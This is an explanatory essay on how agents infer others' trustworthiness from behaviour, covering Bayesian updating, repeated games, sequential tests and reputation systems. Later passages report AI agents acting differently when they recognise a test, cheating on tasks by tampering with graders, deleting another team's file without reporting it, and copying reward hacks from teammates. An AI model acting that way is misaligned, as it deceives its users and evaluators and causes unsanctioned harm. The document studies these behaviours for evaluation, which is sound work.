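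Outside the laboratory, observers can rarely see an agent's intentions, but the agent can state them. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players announce their intended move in a similar game with errors. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating brought high returns but reduced it when returns were lower.

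### Inability

A failure to help can come from a lack of will or a lack of ability, and evidence of one makes the other less likely. *Not so innocent* (Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2013) gives the example of Sally, who watches a child struggle to reach the top shelf of a grocery store and does nothing. People may judge her less harshly if she is 4 feet 11 inches tall than if she plays college basketball, because helping would have been harder for her.

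Their experiments suggest that this reasoning begins early. Children watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another take six to eight tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. When children were asked which puppet they would rather play with, 12 of 16 two-year-olds chose the more competent one, but three-year-olds split evenly. In the journal version, *Not So Innocent*, children still preferred the competent puppet after such a refusal but inferred that the less competent one was nicer. Since both had refused, the children must have judged them by how easily each could have helped.

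An observer can sometimes tell why someone failed just from how they failed, though a missed deadline offers no such clues. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person repeatedly passed food to a chimpanzee and then, on some trials, did not. In one pair of conditions, he either teased the chimpanzee with the food or clumsily dropped it on the way, using similar movements. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that chimpanzees distinguish between people who won't help and people who can't.

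An observer can change the incentives to help tell unwillingness from inability. Suppose a client thinks a supplier is equally likely to be unwilling or incapable. At the usual low pay, either kind would fail 60% of the time, so no number of failures would change the odds. The client now offers high pay for one job, which an unwilling supplier would fail only 10% of the time but an incapable one would still fail 60% of the time. If the supplier fails, the probability that it is incapable rises to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. If it succeeds, the probability that it had been unwilling at the usual pay is 0.9/1.3, or 69%.

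Bayes' rule explains the difference. For any two types A and B,

odds of A against B after an act = odds before × P(act, given A) / P(act, given B)

If both types would perform the act with the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however often the observer sees the act. The observer can tell the types apart only in situations where they would act differently. This is why the agents in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations told altruists from reciprocators faster when they could watch everyone's interactions than when they saw only their own. Watching everyone let them see altruists help players who were known to be selfish, which a reciprocator would not do.

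People seem to infer will and ability together. Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023), in *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence and Effort*, tested this in three experiments with 249 people. Zimmerman (2025), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman*, describes the first, in which observers watched two contestants try separately to lift a box, first for $10 and then for $20, and judged how strong each was. Anyone with a strength of at least 5 out of 10 could lift the box with full effort, so a contestant who failed for $10 but succeeded for $20 must have been strong enough all along. One who failed both times may have been weak or may still not have been trying. Even after both contestants had failed twice, observers gave them some chance of lifting the box together. In the model that best predicted their judgments, observers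 estimated strength and effort jointly.

Varying the difficulty of the task can also help an observer judge ability. Success at an easy task and failure at a hard one are both weak evidence, because they are often seen in skilled and unskilled people alike. In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy* (Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues, 2026), 224 people saw whether someone had solved one arithmetic problem and predicted that person's success on 14 others. A Bayesian model accounted for 89% of the variation in their average predictions, against 39% and 59% for two rules of thumb. But in a second study, participants seemed to ignore whether the person had been given 20 seconds or 40, although success within 20 seconds should in theory be stronger evidence of skill.

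Raising the pay as a test costs money, and it works only if the reward affects effort but not ability. It fails if an incapable supplier can use the extra money to hire somebody better. A supplier that knows the client responds to failure by raising the pay also has a reason to fail at low pay.

### Good conduct while the future matters

Good conduct can also have more than one explanation. An exploiter may behave exactly like a reciprocator as long as it gains more from its partner's future cooperation than from betrayal.

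Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how long this can last. If two players know how many rounds they will play and that both are selfish and rational, theory predicts that they defect throughout. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and colleagues changed one assumption by letting one player, the observer, think there is a small probability *q* that the other can play only tit-for-tat.

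A selfish player now has a reputation to protect. If it ever defects where tit-for-tat would cooperate, the observer knows that it is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. With the payoffs used earlier, count only points above the 1 per round that mutual defection yields, and let *n* be the number of rounds left. A betrayal earns at most 4 points and nothing afterwards. Cooperating after the observer has cooperated costs at most 1 point now, and Kreps and colleagues' proof implies that the selfish player can then expect at least 2*q*(*n* − 2) − 7 points from the later rounds. Cooperation is therefore certainly better when

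2*q*(*n* − 2) − 8 > 4, that is, when *n* > 2 + 6/*q*

If *q* is 10%, the selfish player copies tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. In a 200-round game, the player does this for the first 138 rounds, after which the observer still puts the probability of tit-for-tat at 10%. The formula gives a cautious bound, so the imitation may last longer.

The observer is not necessarily worse off for having a selfish partner during this time. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on *q* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so a long game consists mostly of cooperation. Cooperation can survive even if the observer knows the partner is selfish, as long as the partner isn't sure the observer knows. The observer then gains by pretending to be fooled. Relying on the partner is dangerous near the end of the game, or when betrayal would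 bring an unusually large gain.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had 110 students play two-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. In every round, a player either took some points or gave the partner three times as many. The experiment kept the total at stake fixed but varied how it was divided between the two rounds.

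| Share of the stakes in the second round | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

With 90% of the stakes still to come, cooperating in the first round risked little and could tempt the partner into cooperating when more was at stake, so it was almost worthless as evidence. Even if everyone who cooperated in the second round had also cooperated in the first, only about one first-round cooperator in ten (8/78) would have cooperated again. With equal stakes, the corresponding maximum is one in three. Of the games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 began with mutual cooperation, and both players cooperated again in only 26 of them. Some of those who defected may have been exploiters, but others may have been willing to cooperate and expected their partner not to.

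Observers can allow for selfish motives by asking how a selfish agent would have acted in the same circumstances. Suppose that a reciprocator helps 90% of the time whether or not anyone is watching, while a selfish agent helps 10% of the time when it thinks nobody will find out and 80% of the time when a valuable partner is watching. If an observer starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, seeing an agent give help that it expected to stay secret makes it 90% likely that the agent is a reciprocator. Seeing the same help given in front of the valuable partner makes it only 53% likely. The watched help is almost no evidence of good will, but it isn't evidence of selfishness either, because well-meaning agents also help when others are watching.

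People make a similar allowance. In one study in *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025), 230 people read about someone who did a good deed in front of an audience. Changing only how much the audience mattered to that person affected readers' inferences about the person's wish to look good. In a second study, 87 people played an economic game and adapted their strategies to whether observers could see their reputational motives.

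The Cooperative AI Foundation cites evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise a test, and considers this especially likely in simulated scenarios that look nothing like their normal use. It also distinguishes agents that follow a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from agents that follow it regardless. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when a breach would have no consequences. A test that they recognise cannot tell them apart, because a breach there would have consequences.

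### A tendency to retaliate

Vengeful and forgiving agents act alike until someone wrongs them, and others are least likely to wrong the agents they expect to retaliate. Suppose that a selfish player has ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma left with a partner that has always cooperated. The partner is either mild and never retaliates, or vengeful and defects in every round after the player first defects. If the player defects in every round, it gets 50 points from a mild partner and 14 from a vengeful one. If it waits to defect until the last round, when the partner can no longer respond, it gets 32 points from either. It expects to gain from defecting at once only if it thinks the partner is less than 50% likely to be vengeful. A player that starts out thinking this is 60% likely therefore cooperates until the last round and still thinks it is 60% likely afterwards, even if the partner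 would never have retaliated.

Deliberately provoking a partner puts its cooperation at risk and can reveal less than it seems to. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, if the observer defects, a tit-for-tat player defects in reply. A selfish player posing as a tit-for-tat player does the same, because letting the defection pass would expose it. The observer therefore can't tell which type it faces, or whether the other player would still punish someone at a loss to itself when it had no reputation to protect.

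An observer's own accidents can provide some of this evidence without a deliberate attack. If one in eight of its moves goes wrong, it has a 74% chance of wronging a cooperative partner at least once in ten rounds, and it can watch what the partner does next. But the partner may respond differently at other stakes. In the games where Rand and colleagues showed players each other's intentions, about 15% of players in the version with the smaller benefit punished defections that they could see were accidental. Nobody showed this pattern in the version with the larger benefit, where about 19% of players even forgave a partner that had tried to defect, if the computer had turned the move into cooperation.

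An observer can also look at how the agent treated others who wronged it. The observer needs to know about the provocations too, because a record without retaliation is evidence of mildness if others cheated the agent several times, but not if everyone treated it well.

### Weakness that looks like goodwill

An agent can exploit a partner only if it notices the opportunity and knows how to use it. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be considerate or selfish, and that a considerate agent always cooperates. If a selfish agent would find and take nine in ten chances to cheat, then after five cooperative rounds the observer should be more than 99.99% sure that the agent is considerate. If a selfish agent would find only one chance in ten, the observer should be just 63% sure. An observer that overestimates an agent's skill will therefore infer too much goodwill from its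 cooperation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that when AI agents cooperate because of such "strategic incompetence", their cooperation could be falsely reassuring. It expected that the language models of 2025 were cooperative mainly because they were trained to be helpful and harmless, and that their cooperation would reveal little about later agents trained for other purposes. It recommends tracking how cooperative tendencies change as agents become better at pursuing goals and harder to exploit.

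To tell weakness from goodwill, an evaluator again needs a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. The evaluator can give the agent the same strategic problem in two versions, one in which the winning move hurts a partner and one in which it hurts nobody. If the agent finds the move in the harmless version but doesn't use it in the harmful one, it is holding back, perhaps out of goodwill or fear of the consequences. If it misses the move in both, its cooperation is no evidence of goodwill, and the evaluator should repeat the test whenever the agent's abilities improve.

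## How much evidence is enough, and why do wrong suspicions last?

An observer that judges another agent too early will often be wrong, but if it waits too long, it goes on losing to a cheat or suspecting an honest partner. How much evidence it needs depends mainly on how differently honest and dishonest agents behave. Its own decisions affect how much evidence it gets, because an agent that declines a deal usually never finds out how the deal would have gone.

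### Counting evidence as it arrives

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that an agent is one type rather than another. Suppose an honest supplier fails in 10% of dealings through bad luck, while a cheat fails in 20% because it adds deliberate failures that look like accidents. Each failure doubles the odds that the supplier is a cheat, and each success multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Starting from even odds, five failures in a row make the odds 32 to 1 that the supplier is a cheat, but it takes 25 successes in a row to make them 19 to 1 that it is honest.

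Abraham Wald developed a rule for when to stop collecting evidence while working on tests for military equipment in the Second World War, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The observer sets an upper and a lower bound, multiplies the likelihood ratios as evidence arrives, and decides when the product crosses either bound. To keep each kind of error to about 5%, the observer sets the bounds at 19 (0.95/0.05) and 1/19. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A client that fixed the number of dealings in advance would need about 140 to tell these two suppliers apart with the same error rates, roughly twice the sequential average.

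Logarithms show how long a client needs to expose the cheat, because they turn the multiplication into addition. A failure adds 0.6931 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the case against the supplier, and a success subtracts 0.1178. When the supplier is a cheat, the average change per dealing is

0.2 × 0.6931 − 0.8 × 0.1178 = 0.0444

The client needs a total of 2.944 (the logarithm of 19), which at 0.0444 per dealing would take about 66 dealings. The true average is a little over 70, because the last failure usually carries the odds past 19 to 1. The standard deviation is about 60, so the client would catch some cheats within ten dealings and others only after 150. Armitage warns in *Sequential Analysis* that this variability can be a serious drawback of Wald's test. A cheat that could take a new identity every 20 dealings would usually escape detection.

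The same formula gives the figures for bolder and more cautious cheats, again slightly too low.

| How often the cheat fails | Average dealings to reach 19 to 1 | Deliberate failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2 |
| 30% | 19 | 4 |
| 20% | 66 | 7 |
| 15% | 240 | 12 |
| 12% | 1,400 | 28 |

If the cheat halves its deliberate failures from ten to five in every hundred dealings, the client has to wait almost four times as long for enough evidence, so a patient cheat gets away with more betrayals in total by cheating less often. The client can catch the cheat sooner by looking for evidence that honest suppliers rarely produce. If a cheat forges one invoice in a thousand and an honest supplier submits a false one by accident only once in 100,000, a single false invoice has a likelihood ratio of 100, which is more than enough on its own.

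### Cheats among many honest agents

Even odds are a generous starting point for catching cheats. If only one supplier in a hundred is a cheat, evidence that favors cheating by 19 to 1 raises the probability of cheating to only 16%. The client would need about 170 dealings with the cheat to reach overall odds of 19 to 1.

The murders by the English family doctor Harold Shipman show both difficulties. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims, mostly older women, whose deaths were easy to mistake for natural ones. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a version of Wald's test that compares the deaths among a doctor's patients with the number expected. The test could in theory have raised the alarm at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, but nobody had the necessary data on individual doctors. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*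 (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues got an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and whom they compared him with.

A later trial of the method covered 1,009 doctors and flagged 12, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. More of the same data would not have cleared them, because the test didn't account for the kind of patients they had. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Wald's bounds limit the risk of wrongly accusing one honest agent, but an observer that watches a thousand honest agents should still expect some false alarms.

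### What an agent misses by declining

So far the client has kept dealing with the supplier whatever happened. Usually it would stop once the supplier looked bad enough, and then it would stop learning about the supplier.

Suppose that a kept promise earns the client 1 point and a broken one costs it 1, so that dealing pays on average when the supplier is more than 50% reliable. The client starts with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate of the supplier's reliability is

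(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The client deals as long as this estimate is at least one half, so it stops as soon as failures outnumber successes. For a supplier that keeps its promises with probability *p* above one half, the chance that this ever happens is (1 − *p*)/*p*. A supplier that is 80% reliable has a 0.2/0.8, or 25%, chance of losing the client for good. In four fifths of those cases, the client leaves after the first dealing. If *p* is below one half, failures are certain to outnumber successes eventually, after 1/(1 − 2*p*) dealings on average.

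| Supplier's true reliability | Chance that the client drops it for good | Average dealings before it does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | – |
| 80% | 25% | – |
| 60% | 67% | – |
| 40% | 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.7 |

In this example, a client that trusts a bad supplier keeps seeing its failures and so corrects its mistake, but a client that has dropped a good supplier stays suspicious because it never sees the promises the supplier would have kept. If suppliers' reliabilities are spread evenly, as the prior assumes, the client eventually drops 69% of them, although only half are less than 50% reliable.

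Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. They show that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a bad impression reduces contact without ending it. In his example, a learner samples an option with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, because ten more samples dilute a good first impression more than a single sample dilutes a bad one.

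Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average across all the options they might meet. But he also proves, for normally distributed payoffs and priors, that if learners take larger samples of what they like, most end up with a belief below that average, balanced by a minority with well-founded high opinions.

### Are people too suspicious?

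Experiments suggest that people often underestimate how trustworthy strangers are. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer review two studies in *Trust versus Rationality* in which a person could keep $5 or hand it to a stranger. If they handed it over, the stranger received $20 and could return $10 or keep everything. Participants put the chance of getting money back at 45% in one study and 59% in the other, but 79% and 90% of the strangers, respectively, chose to return it.

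In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether selective feedback sustains such beliefs. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them with money. Some participants then learned what every person had decided, some learned only what those they had trusted had decided, and some learned nothing. Participants were too pessimistic overall, even when paid for accurate estimates, but those who received full feedback were less pessimistic than the other two groups. Jeremy Dean reports in *The Trust Gap* that the 120 participants, who each saw 56 videos and could hand over €7.50, expected 52% of the people they saw to be trustworthy, while 80% were. With full feedback, the estimate rose to 71%, and participants handed over the money about 70% of the time.

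The experiment is good evidence that missing feedback preserves a low opinion of strangers, but participants already held that opinion when it began, and something else may have caused it. In Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, Fetchenhauer and colleagues mention the theory that people underestimate others as a precaution against serious mistakes. Both explanations could be true, since a low opinion that began as a precaution would last longer if nothing corrected it.

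People also have some protection against their own pessimism about others. In the two studies that Dunning and colleagues review, only 30% of participants thought the stranger reliable enough to justify the risk by their own standards, yet 64% and 56% handed over the money. Dunning and colleagues attribute this to a social norm against questioning another person's character. People who follow the norm get evidence about others that they would otherwise miss. An artificial agent that acts strictly on its estimates would lack this protection.

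Wrong suspicions don't always last. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies in which 8,285 participants dealt with the same partners several times. The partner's conduct was by far the strongest influence on how participants' trust changed. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, experience with fair and unfair partners reduced an initial ethnic bias in trust. Participants in these experiments kept meeting the same partners, which people often don't do in ordinary life. Denrell argued earlier, in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, that bad first impressions are more likely to change when people are frequently exposed to one another.

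Whether a bias lasts may also depend on the kind of outcome at stake. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The early draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, were meant to make one bag seem better. No lasting bias appeared when the draws could only win money or nothing, but participants showed signs of one in both their choices and their estimates when the aim was to avoid a bad outcome. Suspicion of a partner who might cause harm also involves trying to avoid a bad outcome.

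### Remedies and what they cost

The client could give a supplier another chance. After a single failure, the client's estimate is one third, so another dealing loses a third of a point on average, but it also provides information. If the supplier succeeds, the estimate returns to one half and the client can resume its usual rule. If the supplier fails, the client can leave for good. On average, the second chance is worth the risk if the client has at least 11 dealings left, including the trial. With fewer, the gains from even a good supplier would be too small to make up for the risk.

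Small trials limit the loss, but they are worse at detecting a deliberate cheat, who has good reason to behave well until more is at stake. Repeated trials can also be worthwhile, because avoiding a reliable supplier can lose more than testing an unreliable one. Each new trial of a supplier that is 40% reliable loses 0.2 points on average, while each missed dealing with one that is 80% reliable forgoes an average of 0.6 points.

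A more generous prior has a similar effect. If the client starts as if it had already seen one or two successes, it tolerates more failures before leaving.

| Imaginary successes at the start | Chance of dropping an 80% reliable supplier for good | Average dealings before dropping a 40% reliable one | Average loss to the 40% reliable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5 | 1 point |
| 1 | 6.3% | 10 | 2 points |
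| 2 | 1.6% | 15 | 3 points |

Each imaginary success cuts the risk of losing the good supplier to a quarter but adds a point to the loss from the bad one. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off more generally. Learners that adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory give new and risky options more of a chance, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

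A client can get the missing evidence without risk by watching the supplier deal with others. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports simulations in which members of larger groups got more evidence about options they had not chosen, because a peer was more likely to have chosen them. The benefit depends on the others judging independently. If five clients each test an 80% reliable supplier separately, the chance that all five drop it is about one in a thousand. If they pool every result from the start and all follow the same rule, they share a single record, and the chance that they all drop the supplier is 25%, the same as for one client.

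Observers can also pick up other people's prejudices. In one study in *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, 339 people watched someone with a strong group bias choose between players. The observers developed a group preference themselves, even when they could see how the unchosen player would have done. Full information may not correct people's own mistakes either. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports two experiments, with 20 people each, in which participants tended to disregard evidence that they had chosen wrongly. Goeschl and Jarke (2017) point out in *Trust, but verify?* that in many economic relationships the only way to learn whether a partner was trustworthy is to pay for monitoring.

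### When to give up early

A sensible policy sometimes means giving up on a good partner. If a client loses 100 times as much from a betrayal as it gains from a kept promise, it comes out ahead on average only when the supplier is more than 99% reliable. A client with a uniform prior would need to see 99 successes and no failures before its estimate reached that level, and it could not safely gather that evidence by dealing with the supplier. So one failure seen from a distance would be reason enough to stay away, even if it was probably an accident.

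A client with plenty of other suppliers also loses little by judging quickly. After one failure, it expects the old supplier to be 33% reliable and an untried one to be 50% reliable, so switching is better unless finding a new supplier is expensive. If reliabilities are spread evenly, a client that keeps switching drops 2.3 suppliers on average, losing a net 1 point on each, before it finds one it keeps for good. The suppliers it keeps are 81% reliable on average. The good suppliers it wrongly dropped bear most of the loss, and they lose far more if other clients learn of the decision and treat it as evidence against them.

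## What can be known about an agent before dealing with it?

Before first dealing with a supplier, a client can look up what happened to the supplier's earlier clients, find out what kind of supplier it is, and ask for a deposit or a certificate. If the supplier is a computer program, the client may even be able to read its code. Gathering this evidence usually costs less than a series of trial dealings, but a dishonest supplier can fake or hide some of it.

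### Scores and chains of trust

Reputation systems often condense a record into one number. In the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, an agent with α good dealings and β bad ones gets a score of

(α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

according to *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026). This is the estimate that the client in the earlier examples made from its own dealings, now applied to other people's. A supplier with 8 good dealings and 2 bad ones scores 75%, one with 80 and 20 scores 79%, and one with no record scores 50%.

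The first two scores are close, but the second is far more certain. TRAVOS, an extension of the system that *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes, measures this certainty as the probability that the supplier's true reliability is close to its score. The probability that it is within ten percentage points is 58% after the 10 dealings and 99% after the 100 dealings.

A good record is worth little if the client knows nothing about the people who supplied it. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, deals with this by passing trust along chains of acquaintance. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with a partner from its good ones and counts negative results as zero. It then divides by the total, so that its trust in all its partners adds up to one. If Alice puts 0.8 of her trust in Bob and 0.2 in Carol, while Bob puts 0.5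 of his in Dan and Carol puts 0.1 of hers in him, Alice's second-hand trust in Dan is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

The system repeats this step with friends of friends, and so on, until the scores stop changing. In a well-connected network, the final scores are the same whichever agent the calculation starts from.

A ring of agents that praise only one another can abuse this method, because trust that reaches the ring never leaves it. If honest agents put 1% of their trust in the ring, it eventually collects all the trust. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of all trust at every step to a few agents that the designers trust from the start. If that share is 15%, the ring ends up with only about 5% of the total, however many members it has. But somebody has to choose these agents, and the scores only rank agents against one another. EigenTrust also counts negative results as zero,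 so an agent treats a partner that has cheated it repeatedly like one it has never met.

### Refusals without reasons

A score that counts only how often an agent helps is lower for agents who refuse to help cheats. Suppose a fifth of the agents who ask Alice for help are known cheats, and she refuses only them. After 50 requests, her beta score is 79%. An agent that refuses a random fifth of requests gets the same score, while one that helps everybody gets 98%.

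Biologists call this kind of record image scoring. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes a dilemma it creates: refusing to help a cheat harms one's own reputation, but helping the cheat removes the penalty for cheating. Low scores can also spread, because if Carol refuses to help Alice on account of Alice's low score, Carol's score falls too.

The economist Robert Sugden's alternative, called standing, takes account of who asked for help. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone who is also in good standing.

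| What Alice does | Effect under image scoring | Effect under standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | Her score rises | She keeps her good standing |
| Refuses someone in good standing | Her score falls | She loses her good standing |
| Refuses someone in bad standing | Her score falls | She keeps her good standing |

According to the same review, Ohtsuki and Iwasa compared these and other rules and found that standing strategies did better than scoring strategies in most cases.

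Judging agents by standing requires more information, however. Whether Alice's refusal of Bob was fair depends on Bob's standing, which depends on the standing of those he had refused. A central register can store each agent's current standing and update it after every act. Without one, observers who saw different events may disagree about Bob and therefore about Alice, as Bayesian Reciprocators can.

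People seem to withhold judgment on someone who refuses to help a cheat. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), participants judged people in everyday scenarios and rated such justified refusals as neither good nor bad. In theory, cooperation is stable only if people count these refusals as good. An agent that relies on human ratings should therefore not assume that people who punished cheats were given credit for it.

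### False ratings and fresh identities

Ratings may be false. Sellers can have accomplices praise them, and competitors can slander them. Honest raters may also keep quiet for fear of retaliation. On eBay, buyers who complained risked a bad rating in return until 2008, when the company stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

One defence is to discard ratings that disagree with the majority. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a version by Whitby and colleagues. The system first calculates a seller's score from all ratings, then removes any buyer whose own experience would make that score very improbable. It recalculates the score and repeats the process until no more buyers are removed.

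Suppose ten honest buyers each report that a seller delivered twice and failed eight times. If the seller adds three fake buyers with ten good reports each, its score is 39% at first. The filter then removes the fakes, because their perfect records are incompatible with that score, and the score drops to 21%. With 30 fake buyers, the first score is 80%. The honest buyers' reports are now the incompatible ones, so the filter removes them and the seller ends up with 99.7%. A filter that works against a few false identities thus makes the score less accurate when there are many. Computer scientists call one agent's use of many identities a Sybil attack.

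In TRAVOS, a client judges each witness by that witness's own record instead. The client stores what the witness said about earlier suppliers and how its own dealings with them turned out. If a witness has often described suppliers as 90% reliable and half of those dealings went badly, the client gives little weight to its next "90%". This protects a client from a crowd of liars, but only after the client has tested some of their advice, which a newcomer has not yet done.

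An exploiter can also escape a bad record by taking a new name. In the beta system, a blank record scores 50%, so any agent with more bad dealings than good ones raises its score this way. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) shows that when agents can change names freely, communities have to treat newcomers worse than established members to keep cooperation going.

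With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the earlier examples, an exploiter that betrays a different partner in every round and changes its name each time gets 5 points a round, against 3 for honest cooperation. If every newcomer must first go through one round in which it cooperates while its partner defects, the exploiter gets 0 and 5 in turn, or 2.5 on average, which is less than it would get by cooperating honestly. But each honest newcomer also loses 3 points in that first round. A fee of more than 2 points for each new name would deter the exploiter too, and honest agents would pay it only once.

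An operator can replace the model behind a software agent and keep the agent's name, so that years of good ratings describe a program that is no longer in use.

### What a label can tell

An agent with no record of its own may still belong to a group that has one. Group membership is often a poor guide to individual people, but two copies of the same AI model have the same parameters, so the behavior of one is direct evidence about the other.

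The security company Gray Swan began publishing such evidence in December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some cheats tamper with the program that scores the work, and others cross a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

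| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models differ enough to matter, even though the individual figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. A client would need to know the exact version, since the developer's name alone is much less useful. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

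It is less clear whether these figures predict how an agent treats other agents. Most task cheating deceives the agent's own user or the program that grades it, whereas a client wants to know how the agent treats the other side in a deal. An agent may serve its user faithfully by exploiting everybody else. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if it could get its user a better deal. Even within Gray Swan's tests, a good result on one hazard doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in documents and web pages, but they cheated more often than the leaders.

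An agent's surroundings can matter as much as its model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A client that knows a stranger's model therefore still lacks important evidence if it doesn't know what the stranger has recently seen.

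### When most of the accused are innocent

Labels are also useful because they tell an observer how common exploiters are in a group, and this affects the meaning of every other test. Suppose that 5% of agents are exploiters and that a test classifies both exploiters and other agents correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, it gives these results:

| | Exploiters | Other agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
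| The test flags them | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| The test clears them | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged agents, or 32%, are exploiters, while just 0.6% of the cleared agents are. The test is therefore much more reliable when it clears an agent than when it flags one. A client that turns away every flagged agent avoids nine tenths of the exploiters and loses a tenth of its potential good partners, which may be acceptable if other partners are easy to find. Attacking the flagged agents or publishing their names as cheats would be a serious mistake, because two thirds of them are innocent.

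If 40% of the agents in a group were exploiters, 86% of those flagged would be exploiters. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the original 32% to 81% among agents flagged by both, provided that the two tests' mistakes are independent.

These calculations treat each agent as either an exploiter or not. Gray Swan's figures count runs instead, so a rate of 8% means that agents cheated in 8% of runs, not that one copy in twelve is a cheat and the rest are honest. Any copy may cheat in some situations, and the client would learn more by finding out which situations those are.

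### Signals that a cheat can't afford

Any supplier can easily promise to be honest, so a dishonest one will promise it too. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can be informative if it is harder or more expensive for one type of agent to send than for another, or if one type gains less from sending it.

Suppose an honest supplier expects 20 future dealings with a profit of 1 point each, while a cheat can gain 5 points from a single betrayal and then loses its customers. A supplier that spends 10 points on something of no use to a cheat, such as offices it can't resell, shows that it expects to stay. The honest supplier still makes 10 points, but a cheat would lose 5. Only the honest supplier would still profit after any expense between 5 and 20 points.

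A deposit does the same with less waste, since an honest supplier gets it back. The supplier leaves money with a third party and loses it if somebody proves a betrayal. To deter a cheat, the deposit must be larger than

gain from the betrayal / probability of proving it

If only 40% of betrayals can be proved, a deposit must exceed 12.5 points to deter a supplier who would gain 5 points by betrayal. The third party must also be good at telling betrayals from accidents, or honest suppliers will lose their deposits too.

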